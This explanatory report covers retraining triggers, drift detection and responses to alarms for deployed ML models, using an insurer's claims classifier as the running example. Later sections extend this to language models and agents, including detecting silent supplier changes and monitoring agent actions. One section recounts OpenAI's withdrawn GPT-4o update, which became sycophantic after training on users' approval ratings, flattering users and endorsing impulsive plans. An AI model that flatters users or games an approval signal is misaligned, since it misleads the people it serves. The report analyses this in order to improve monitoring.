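A hybrid policy can retrain on a few fixed dates and also when a trigger fires. The fixed dates limit the damage from changes the detector misses, and the trigger shortens the wait after changes it catches. Dasari lists this combination as future work.

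Commercial tools already support combining scheduled and event-driven retraining. DataRobot allows up to five retraining policies per deployed model, each of which starts on a schedule, when accuracy declines or when drift increases. A team can set up a quarterly policy alongside a drift policy. It can also add a drift or accuracy trigger to the existing schedule of a retraining job it has coded itself. A policy can't restart while it is running, but two policies for the same model can run at once, so the team has to prevent conflicts between triggered and scheduled retraining.

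Suppose the insurer retrains every 90 days, and its error rate stays near 10% between retrainings. Then windscreen cover ends, which adds 18 errors a day. The insurer wants two weeks of labelled claims from after the change before it retrains, and it has them on the evening of day 21. The next scheduled retraining is, on average, 45 days later. A trigger would already have fired, so the insurer could retrain on day 21 and avoid 45 × 18 = 810 errors, which would cost $8,100.

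If every retraining restarts the 90-day clock, an extra one costs the insurer only half a retraining on average, because it postpones all later dates. The net gain is $8,100 − $2,500 = $5,600 per change. A CUSUM with a threshold of 7 raises a false alarm about every 20 months, which would cost about $1,500 a year if each one led to a retraining. Adding the trigger is worthwhile if changes of this size happen more than about once every four years.

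A trigger used alongside scheduled retraining should compare the error rate with the level expected on that day, which allows for the normal decline between retrainings. In the earlier example of steady drift, the error rate rises by 7 points over the 71 days between retrainings, so a trigger set at a rise of 3 points would fire before every scheduled retraining and replace the schedule.

A retraining budget also needs protection. The insurer could reserve two of its six retrainings a year for alarms and impose a cool-down after each. The running debt that Piaseczny and colleagues use protects the budget continuously.

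The insurer can also adapt the interval of its retraining schedule. At each retraining, it can run the old and new classifiers on the same recent claims and divide the difference in error rate by the days since the last retraining. This estimates how fast the model is going stale, which the formula for the best interval requires. If the new classifier is better by 3.5 points after 71 days instead of the expected 7 points, the next interval should be about 100 days. The threshold CARA rule of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis and the learned policy DARE instead decide at each batch whether to retrain.

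Responses that take few resources can also follow different rules from those that take many. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) studied models that choose among options supplied by the calling software and attach a probability to their answer. The software accepts answers above a probability threshold meant to guarantee a certain accuracy. In a preregistered experiment, a triggered retraining loop did not meet its criterion for success against the best alternative. It did avoid needless retraining when a change left the model's accuracy intact, using resources equivalent to recalibrating the probabilities alone. When a change did reduce accuracy, resetting the acceptance threshold in every time window kept the accuracy guarantee more often. That exploratory result suggests recalibrating on a schedule and reserving full retraining for alarms.

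### Conditions that favour each response

Scheduled retraining suits steady drift, because a detector adds little when the performance lost since the last retraining is predictable. A schedule is also safer for a team that can retrain only a few times or has no history to calibrate a threshold. To set the interval, Evidently AI suggests training a model on an old part of the data, applying it to each later day, week or month, and checking when its accuracy starts to fall. The same test shows how much new data a useful retraining needs.

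A trigger works better than a schedule when changes are rare, large and lasting, labels arrive quickly, and retraining is expensive. The team needs enough past data to measure the false-alarm rate, and the threshold must suit the model that will run. A trigger based on input changes makes sense only where those changes are known to harm accuracy.

*Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) shows that, for sudden changes and a limited budget, the best training policy depends on how the time between changes is distributed. The date helps predict the next change if, for example, contracts change every January, but not if a change is equally likely on every day.

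Neither response helps if disturbances usually end before the new model goes live, in which case the insurer should shorten its 10-day release process before refining its trigger. The insurer doesn't need to detect changes it makes itself. For example, it decides when windscreen cover ends, so it can schedule retraining for three weeks after that date, when two weeks of claims under the new terms will have labels.

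## Which action an alarm should start

Most of the experiments on triggers treat retraining as the only response to an alarm. But a broken feed needs repair, a faulty release needs replacing, and a false alarm needs nothing at all. The insurer can choose from at least eight actions, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most disruptive:

| Action | What the insurer does | Cost if the alarm was false | How to undo it |
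|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the measurement | Almost none | Nothing to undo |
| Alert a person | An engineer looks at the feeds and the figures | About an hour's work | Nothing to undo, but people learn to ignore false alerts |
| Collect labels | A senior adjuster decides 50 random claims a day early | Little, because adjusters settle every claim anyway | Stop the audit |
| Recalibrate | Adjusts the classifier's probabilities with one or two new numbers | Slightly noisier probabilities | Restore the old numbers |
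| Send cases elsewhere | Adjusters or a simpler model decide the doubtful claims | Slower decisions | Send the claims back |
| Roll back | Restores the previous version | Whatever the newer version had gained | Release the newer version again |
| Retrain | Fits, checks and releases a new classifier | $5,000 and the risk of a worse model | Restore the old file |
| Switch off | Adjusters handle all 200 claims a day unaided | The whole benefit of the classifier | Switch it on again |

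Undoing an action restores the software but does not reverse the decisions the software has already made. If an insurer runs a bad classifier for a week before restoring the old one, it will already have wrongly rejected some customers.

Sending cases to people can affect some groups more than others. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict weeks of repeated severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. Their system gave no prediction for cases far from its training data and left those cases to clinicians. This generally improved the remaining predictions, but 8.4% of patients from lower-income households went without a prediction for more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households.

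Operators sometimes take the drastic step of switching a model off. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert that hospitals had to deactivate during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing patient population.

### Thresholds for cheap and costly actions

The insurer can act on a false alarm or fail to act on a real one. It can weigh these two errors for any action with the inequality used earlier for retraining. An action is worth taking when the probability of a real problem exceeds the cost of the action divided by the damage it would prevent.

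Suppose an alert costs $100 of an engineer's time, and without it the insurer would notice a 5-point rise in the error rate a month later, after $3,000 of extra errors. The alert is worth sending if the probability of a real problem is above 100/3,000, or about 3%. Alarms from the earlier drift test are real 15% of the time, which is enough to justify alerting an engineer but below the 28% needed to justify retraining.

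An audit can help the insurer decide whether to retrain. With 250 audited claims, the insurer detects a 5-point rise 80% of the time and gets a false positive 5% of the time, so a positive result multiplies the odds of a real problem by 80/5 = 16. Odds of 15 to 85 become 240 to 85, a probability of 74%, which justifies retraining if it would fix the problem. A negative result lowers the probability to about 4%. Because an alarm only starts an audit, the insurer can give the drift test a low threshold and reserve expensive retraining for alarms that the audit confirms.

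The damage an action prevents matters as much as the expense and disruption it causes, so even a drastic action can sometimes have a low threshold. If a faulty model could lead to a patient's death and clinicians can work without it, a hospital should switch the model off on fairly weak evidence of a fault.

### Feed, release or world

An alarm shows that a measurement has moved but not why. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, covers root-cause analysis after detection and before correction. The insurer can do much of that analysis with three quick tests:

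1. Compare the stored inputs of ten recent claims with the documents that customers and garages sent. If they differ, the feed is broken.
2. Score last month's stored claims again. If nobody has released a new model since, the classifier should reproduce its old predictions exactly. If it doesn't, something has changed in the software around it.
3. Score this week's labelled claims with the previous version. If that version does clearly better, the latest release is probably at fault.

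If all three tests come back clean, the world has probably changed, and the insurer should look for the kinds of claim in which the new errors concentrate. The cause then determines the response:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Suitable action | Action to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken feed | Stored inputs differ from the documents | Repair the feed, and let adjusters decide meanwhile | Retraining on the bad inputs |
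| Faulty release | Errors start on the release date, and the previous version does better | Roll back | Waiting ten days for a new model |
| Change in the world | Inputs are correct, and both versions make the new errors | Recalibrate or retrain | Rolling back |

Automated diagnosis can also fail without warning. Roy and colleagues used synthetic data to test a diagnostic designed to tell whether a gap in error rates between patient groups came from the model relying on proxies for group membership or from unreliable labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when the researchers gave it the wrong list of proxy inputs, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

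### How retraining preserves a fault

Suppose the feed of repair estimates starts sending zeros, and this raises the classifier's error rate from 10% to 25%. The best possible classifier without repair estimates would get 16% wrong. If an alarm starts retraining automatically, the following happens:

1. The system trains a new classifier on recent claims, and the classifier learns to ignore the zero estimates.
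2. The error rate falls from 25% to 16%, which looks like a successful repair.
3. The system resets its monitoring and adopts 16% errors and zero estimates as the new normal.
4. No trigger fires again, because every monitor now compares the broken feed with itself.

The insurer keeps making 12 extra errors a day, which cost about $44,000 a year. If someone eventually repairs the feed, the return of real estimates will look like drift and raise an alarm, but the classifier still won't use them.

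Scheduled retraining can preserve the fault in the same way. The retraining job should therefore reject data that fail the operational checks. Those checks should use a reference that only a person can change.

Rolling back fixes a faulty release because the previous version worked under the same conditions a few days earlier. It doesn't fix drift. When windscreen cover ends, the previous classifier makes the same mistakes as the current one, since the insurer trained both on claims from before the change. Under steady drift, rolling back increases errors. If a model's error rate grows by 0.1 percentage points a day, a version that is 71 days older is about 7 points less accurate. Recurring drift is an exception, because a version from last winter might handle frost damage better than one trained over the summer.

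### Clinical comparisons of the actions

Some of the most useful comparisons of what to do after an alarm come from medicine. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

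The trigger didn't need outcomes because it tested the model's outputs. Every day, it used the maximum mean discrepancy test to compare the latest 14 days with earlier data. The researchers compared three responses: leaving the model locked, updating it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, and updating it when the test found a shift. Updating after a detected shift gave better results than updating at fixed intervals. During the pandemic, it also gave better results than leaving the model locked.

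The size of the benefit is doubtful. The article reports that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 over the locked model. Since the AUC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. But the article also reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model in five large diagnostic groups, so 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also tuned the significance level, sample size and amount of training data without naming a separate period for tuning, which would favour the triggered method. According to the text, the best version updated "every 120 days", so it is unclear how much the trigger affected when updates happened.

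The study also shows why an alarm needs a diagnosis. The monitor detected shifts when one hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests (blood tests for heart failure and clots) it ran. The AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Fewer test results could mean that doctors ordered fewer tests or that a laboratory feed lost some results, and the model's outputs don't show which happened. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, the monitor detected no shift.

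Recalibration, which Subasri and colleagues did not test, may be enough when a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth. By 2024, a model that was never retrained had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for one retrained weekly. But its forecast of the beds needed each day was off by an average of 10.6 beds, compared with 1.8 for the weekly retrained model.

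The exact bed figures need checking, because with 187 patients a day and predictions of the reported quality, chance alone should cause an average error of about 3.7 beds, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The difference between the two models is still large. The old model mostly underestimated admissions among high-risk patients, so recalibration might have removed much of its error without a new model. Williams and colleagues did not test this, as they compared only retraining intervals.

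Recalibration keeps the model's inputs and weights and adjusts only its final probability p:

ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Intercept recalibration estimates a from recent outcomes and leaves b at 1, which moves all probabilities up or down together. Estimating b as well also corrects probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. In the earlier example, where non-payable claims become twice as common but look the same as before, the odds of rejection for every claim rise by a factor of 2.4, so setting a to ln 2.4 ≈ 0.88 corrects the probabilities. Intercept recalibration would not help after windscreen cover ends, because it would raise the probability of rejection for every claim when only windscreen claims have changed.

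Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared these options in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from a 2015 survey of US students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four. For each survey, they tested four responses with 250 to 4,000 new labels, repeating every test 50 times.

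With 250 labels, refitting the whole model lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Typically, only 19 to 27 of the 250 students reported an attempt, too few to re-estimate the weights of 14 inputs. With 1,000 labels, intercept recalibration brought the probabilities within the study's limits in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. In 2021, when the old score was still well calibrated, updating mainly added noise. The study used anonymous surveys, with no deployed system or alarm, so it tested the updating methods but not a trigger for them.

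Earlier clinical work supports this. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating was better than none, but that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data. A monitoring system can also select the type of update. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues followed a kidney-injury model for six years. Their procedure tested which update the data supported, and led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than both the original and a version retrained every year.

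*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested a trigger based on calibration. After every 500 new COVID-19 patients in New York, the system checked a model's calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if miscalibration exceeded a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals.

These studies support making the smallest update that corrects the error, especially when new labels are scarce. The evidence comes mainly from risk scores, where the exact probability matters. A classifier that has to learn new rules, such as the end of windscreen cover, still needs retraining.

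The choice of training data can matter as much as the decision to retrain. Bilionis and colleagues divided each of four diabetes datasets into six periods. Retraining on only the newest period gave an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as never retraining (0.59 to 0.62). Retraining on all past data gave 0.64 to 0.65. A random sample of past data no larger than one period did as well, so quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. One period contained about 20 patients, each with many weeks of data, while the random sample covered many more patients.

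After windscreen cover ends, the insurer should therefore keep its old claims for car and water damage and discard only the old windscreen claims.

If the alarm concerns a gap between groups, recalibrating each group separately may not help. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, this narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs, while choosing a separate decision threshold for each group narrowed it in all 48. An insurer would have to check whether the law allows different thresholds for different groups of customers.

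### Checks before a new model takes over

The insurer should replace the current classifier with a retrained one only if the retrained one performs better on claims that neither has seen. It should hold out the latest week of labelled claims for this comparison, because a random sample from the whole training period would mostly test performance under old conditions.

If the two classifiers disagree on 10% of the week's 1,400 claims, chance typically shifts the measured difference in their error rates by about 0.85 percentage points. Retraining costs $5,000 and the adjusters' time costs $4,000, so a new classifier has to be 2.5 points better to repay its cost over 180 days. A new classifier with no real advantage would appear that much better in fewer than one in 500 tests. The insurer could accept a smaller gain because part of the money is already spent by the time of the test, but keeping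 the 2.5-point threshold also guards against replacing a sound model for little benefit.

Many decisions can change even when the error rate does not. Two classifiers that each get 10% of claims wrong may disagree on up to 20% of them, or 40 claims a day. In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive retrainings. Frequent flips affected 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones. The insurer should therefore count flips and compare error rates by region and type of claim before it approves a candidate.

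In parallel running, the candidate scores live claims while the old classifier still makes the decisions. This can expose faults that a holdout test misses, such as an input that arrives in a different format in the live system. DataRobot uses parallel running by default. A retraining policy adds the new model as a "challenger", and owners can require approval before it replaces the deployed one. The platform doesn't let these challengers score past data, because some of it may have been in their training set. With three days of parallel running, the insurer would see missing inputs, slow responses and flips without waiting for outcomes.

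Gradual release limits the damage from errors that the other checks miss. If the new classifier decides 10% of claims at first and gets 30% of them wrong, it causes 4 extra errors a day instead of 40. A week at 10% covers only 140 claims, which is too few to show which classifier is better, because chance moves the error rate by 2.5 points. The insurer should keep the old model file and the code that prepares its inputs until the new classifier has passed its first full week of outcomes.

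### Cool-downs and the return to normal

The length of a cool-down depends on the action. Repeated alerts about one fault should go into a single open incident, and new alerts can start as soon as an engineer has fixed the fault. After a recalibration or retraining, the accuracy trigger still waits until the 14th evening, as in the original rule. After a rollback, the system should not automatically release the newer version again, or it could alternate between the two versions.

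A temporary measure also needs a condition that ends it. If the insurer started extra checks whenever the weekly error rate exceeded 13% and ended them as soon as it fell below 13%, the checks would start and stop repeatedly while the true rate was near 13%. Setting a lower limit for ending the checks prevents this. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would meet an 11% limit in 89% of weeks, while one still at 13% would meet it in about 1%.

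After repairing a failed feed, the insurer should also rescore the affected claims with the correct inputs and keep the faulty records out of training data and reference windows. Otherwise the model could learn from those records at the next scheduled retraining, weeks after the repair.

### What regulators want settled in advance

Regulators can limit which actions a trigger may start. For medical devices in the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates that a manufacturer plans before approval. The notice of the guidance's previous edition in the Federal Register (2024) lists three parts of such a plan:

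- the planned modifications to the software
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new marketing submission for each. The guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, the plan for a hospital risk score could cover recalibrating its intercept with a named data source and a fixed test. If a trigger started any other kind of update, that update would fall outside the plan.

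Few manufacturers seem to have used this freedom. Bilionis and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which few approved devices had any reported retraining after release. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a final guidance on change control plans for medical devices generally.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts more weight on monitoring and reporting. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan included in the technical documentation. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to health or property, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

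Article 73 also prohibits the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. A trigger that overwrites the old model could destroy evidence of those causes, so the provider should archive the model, its inputs and its logs before any automatic change.

Both articles concern high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that apply to these systems. The insurer's classifier is probably not high-risk, because the act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not settling damage claims.

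### A complete specification for the claims classifier

The insurer needs separate trigger conditions for feed failure, suspected drift and confirmed loss of accuracy, because each justifies a different response. Feed failure takes priority, and retraining must wait until the feed works again. Only the accuracy condition can detect the end of windscreen cover, on about day 9. The table assumes that 2% of the values in each input are normally missing or impossible. A repair estimate of zero counts as impossible.

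| Part | Feed failure | Suspected drift | Confirmed loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Missing or impossible values in each of the 14 inputs | Distribution of each of the 14 inputs | Errors on all claims with known outcomes |
| Window | Blocks of 50 claims, about a quarter of a day | One week (1,400 claims), to include every weekday | All outcomes since the CUSUM was last at zero, so that evidence accumulates |
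| Reference | 2% bad values, the normal share | The 18,000 claims of the first three months, enough to make chance variation in the reference small | The 10% error rate of the same three months |
| Detector | A count, updated after every claim | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, once a week | CUSUM for a rise from 10% to 15%, because a 5-point gain repays a retraining in 50 days |
| Threshold | 8 bad values in a block, which chance produces about once in seven years | A gap of 0.048, which chance exceeds about four times a year, often enough for a cheap audit | 12, for roughly one false alarm a year even if clustering doubles the variance of the error count |
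| Persistence rule | None, because 8 bad values can't come from one odd claim | None, because the audit provides confirmation | No single day adds more than 8, so one hailstorm can't take the sum from zero to 12 |
| Action | Alert an engineer, let adjusters decide all claims, and block retraining | Audit 50 random claims a day for 5 days, enough to detect a 5-point rise, and start a diagnosis if 33 or more of the 250 are wrong | Diagnose, then repair, roll back, recalibrate or retrain, and release a retrained classifier only if it wins by 2.5 points on 1,400 held-out claims, which repays its cost in 180 days |
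| Cool-down | None, because a second failure needs the same response | 4 weeks for the same input, which limits a harmless shift to 13 audits a year instead of 52 | Until the 14th evening after a new version goes live, when its first full week of outcomes is in |
| Return to normal | At most 3 bad values in a full block, which a working feed achieves 98% of the time | Fewer than 33 errors in the audit, the result for about 94% of false alarms | Error rate below 11% over 1,400 claims, which a classifier with a 10% error rate achieves 89% of the time |
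| Reset | The count returns to zero, the 2% reference stays, and faulty records stay out of training data | The reference changes only when a retrained classifier goes live | The sum returns to zero, and 10% stays the reference until three months of new outcomes allow a precise replacement |

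## Triggers for language models and agents

The claims classifier gives one of two answers, and an adjuster eventually determines which was right. Suppose the insurer also rents a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, to draft 200 letters a day explaining the insurer's decisions. Two good letters about the same claim may not share a sentence, so there is no single correct letter to check a draft against. The model runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier can change it without telling the insurer.

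Later the insurer turns the model into an agent, which can act through software tools, for example by requesting documents or paying claims. Paying one large claim into the wrong account does more damage than a hundred clumsy letters, but it hardly changes the agent's average success rate.

### Substitutes for a label

The insurer can measure several other things, but each can move when the letters are no worse than before:

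| Signal | What the insurer measures | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | Share of 200 stored requests whose answers pass set checks, such as stating the right amount | Chance variation between runs |
| Scores from a second model | Share of live letters that a scoring model rates as acceptable | A change in the scoring model |
| Complaints and ratings | Complaints per 1,000 letters | Anger about the decision, not the letter |
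| Refusals and tool errors | Share of requests the model declines, share of tool calls that fail | New kinds of request, an outage in the tool |
| Monitor over sequences of actions | Agent sessions that appear to be heading for a forbidden outcome | The monitor's own mistakes |

Refusals and tool errors are the easiest signals to collect because software can count them without judging quality, much as it runs operational checks on a data feed.

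Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with a stored correct one. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is hard with language models because their answers vary from one request to the next. It cites a study in which 60% to 70% of coding tasks produced no identical test outputs across repeated requests. The insurer's checks should therefore test properties of a letter, such as the amount and the deadline for an appeal, and accept any wording.

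Suppose the answers normally pass on 90% of the 200 prompts. The pass rate then has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points from chance alone. A run with 28 or more failures, which is a pass rate of 86% or less, happens by chance 4.3% of the time, so a fall of 4 points is the smallest that is significant at the 5% level in a single run. But if the true pass rate has dropped to 86%, nearly half of all runs will still have fewer than 28 failures. The true rate has to fall by about 6 points before a single run has an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the insurer runs the test every evening and wants only one false alarm a year, it has to set the threshold at 33 failures per run, a fall of 6.5 points.

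This calculation treats the prompts as a fresh random sample each time. Repeating the same prompts usually gives less variation. If 170 of them always pass, 10 always fail and 20 pass half the time, the average is still 90%, but a fall of 2.5 points happens by chance in only 2% of runs. The insurer can measure how much its own results vary by running the set 20 times before monitoring starts. The extra precision applies only to those 200 prompts, so a decline on kinds of letter missing from the set would go undetected.

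### Silent changes by a supplier

Suppliers commonly let customers request a fixed version of a model, but customers have little means of checking that they receive it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a detector for unannounced changes that costs almost nothing to run:

1. Every hour, it sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests a single token in reply.
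2. It records the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens.
3. It averages each token's log probability over 24 requests, does the same for the adjacent 24, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

These numbers fluctuate even when the model has not changed, partly because the server batches each request with other customers' requests. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

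The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a particular model) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, accounted for 34 of them, or roughly one a year per endpoint. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had about one per endpoint every four years, but that rate rests on only three changes. None of the four suppliers that the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

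In laboratory tests on deliberately altered models, the detector performed slightly better overall than a set of 100 algebra questions, though the margins of error overlapped. It was far more sensitive to some small changes, reliably detecting the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the questions reliably detected removal only when about one in sixteen was gone. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with the detector and $332 with the questions.

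*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for detecting model changes using only the text of replies. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model chooses its most probable token, so most prompts always produce the same first token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small numerical differences on the server determine which one appears. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce either token now produces only one.

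The method finds such prompts by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get differing replies. Every day for 23 days, the researchers sent up to five of them, three times each, to 53 endpoints. They measured the distance between the new replies and a reference sample on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a change when the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of the changes matched a supplier's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one model now went to a different one. The true number of changes may be higher, because a change that breaks an even tie between two replies gives a distance of only about 0.5, which is the threshold.

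Dima and colleagues use longer texts and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a Bonferroni correction, to features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. Their experiments compared models of very different ability, which is easier than detecting an update to one model. The insurer would have to keep the prompts fixed, because a storm would also change the vocabulary of its live letters.

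None of these methods measures whether the letters have become better or worse. An alarm about the supplier's model, like an alarm about inputs, is a reason to investigate. The insurer can send the one-token request every hour and run its 200 test prompts when the reply changes. If the pass rate holds, the insurer only needs a new reference for the detector. If the pass rate falls, the insurer can switch to another version or supplier.

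### Drift in the scoring model

A scoring model can grade every live letter, but the score depends on two models. Suppose 90% of letters are good, and the scoring model accepts 97% of the good ones and 27% of the bad ones. The measured pass rate is

0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 27% = 90%

Now the scoring model's supplier updates it, and it becomes stricter, accepting 90% of good letters and 20% of bad ones. The measured rate falls to 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 20% = 83%, although the letters are as good as before. The measured rate would also be 83% if the scoring model had stayed the same and the share of good letters had fallen to 80%, so the measured rate alone doesn't show which change occurred. A more lenient scoring model can also hide a real decline. If it accepts every good letter and half of the bad ones, the measured rate is still 90% when only 80% of letters are good.

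To tell them apart, the insurer can keep an archive of 200 old letters that its staff have graded, and have the scoring model grade them every week. The archived letters don't change, so a shift in their scores beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the scoring model or the instructions it receives. The insurer should then correct or replace the scoring model before acting on the live scores. It should also occasionally grade a few new letters by hand, because a scoring model that still grades old letters correctly may misgrade letters written in a new style.

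The two studies of silent changes did not examine scoring models separately, but a scoring model that the insurer rents through the same kind of endpoint is exposed to the same changes. If the same supplier also provides the letter-writing model, both models could change on the same day.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes which signals the company had before the release:

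- The automated evaluations generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives the old model to some users and the new one to others, people seemed to like the new one.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

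More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped detect the sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a small test group can supply precise averages. The problem was that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the A/B tests used the same kind of rating to measure success. The two signals were not independent, because a model trained to win approval could be expected to do well on a test of approval.

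The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, about three days after the release began, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the release began.

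OpenAI responded by adding a pre-release trigger. Behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B results are good. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process. It specified the signal and the action for the new trigger but no threshold, so someone still has to decide how much unease among testers is enough to block a launch.

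### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes failure events, not drift. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve the company's Claude models made some answers worse:

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
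| Misconfigured servers inserted stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler bug interfered with the choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 days |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. They rose sharply on 29 August, the same day a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody immediately connected the two. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had few examples to study.

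Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Another likely reason is the small size of the first fault, which initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On a test with a normal pass rate of 90%, the overall rate would fall by only 0.7 points even if every misrouted request failed, and detecting that drop would take about 11,000 prompts. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. If misrouted requests then passed 60% of the time, the overall rate would fall by 4.8 points, which a 200-prompt test could barely detect.

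The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average does not reflect. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message.

The GPT-4o update reached all users within two days of a known release, so the cause was easy to identify. Anthropic's problem had three overlapping causes, with different symptoms on different platforms. Logging every change, including routine ones, alongside the complaint rate would have made the jump in complaints on 29 August easier to explain.

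Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where routing errors can appear, and that it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had mitigated all three causes by 12 September and marked the incident resolved on 17 September. The postmortem doesn't state which evaluation result would start an investigation or a rollback, so the continuous evaluations are a better signal but not yet a complete trigger condition.

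### When one event is enough

A single Thai word in an English letter can justify an alarm. Suppose a working model includes a Thai word in one of every million letters, and a faulty model in one of every thousand. One occurrence is then 1,000 times as probable under the fault. By contrast, one failed test prompt is only 1.6 times as probable when the failure rate is 16% as when it is 10%, so the insurer has to collect many failures before they are strong evidence that the rate has risen.

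A single event can also justify action because of the damage it does. If the insurer's agent has always had a 1 in 100,000 chance per action of paying the wrong account, a wrong payment is no evidence of drift. The insurer should still stop the agent, because the next wrong payment could cost as much as the first. Testing before release gives little protection against such events. If the agent completes 200 test tasks without a forbidden payment, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, or three forbidden payments a day at 200 tasks a day.

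| | Trigger based on an average | Trigger based on one event |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | More failures than chance explains | An outcome that is very unlikely in normal operation, or too harmful to risk again |
| What the team must define | Window, reference and threshold | The forbidden event, and who may declare a false alarm |
| Usual first action | Diagnose | Pause, then diagnose |
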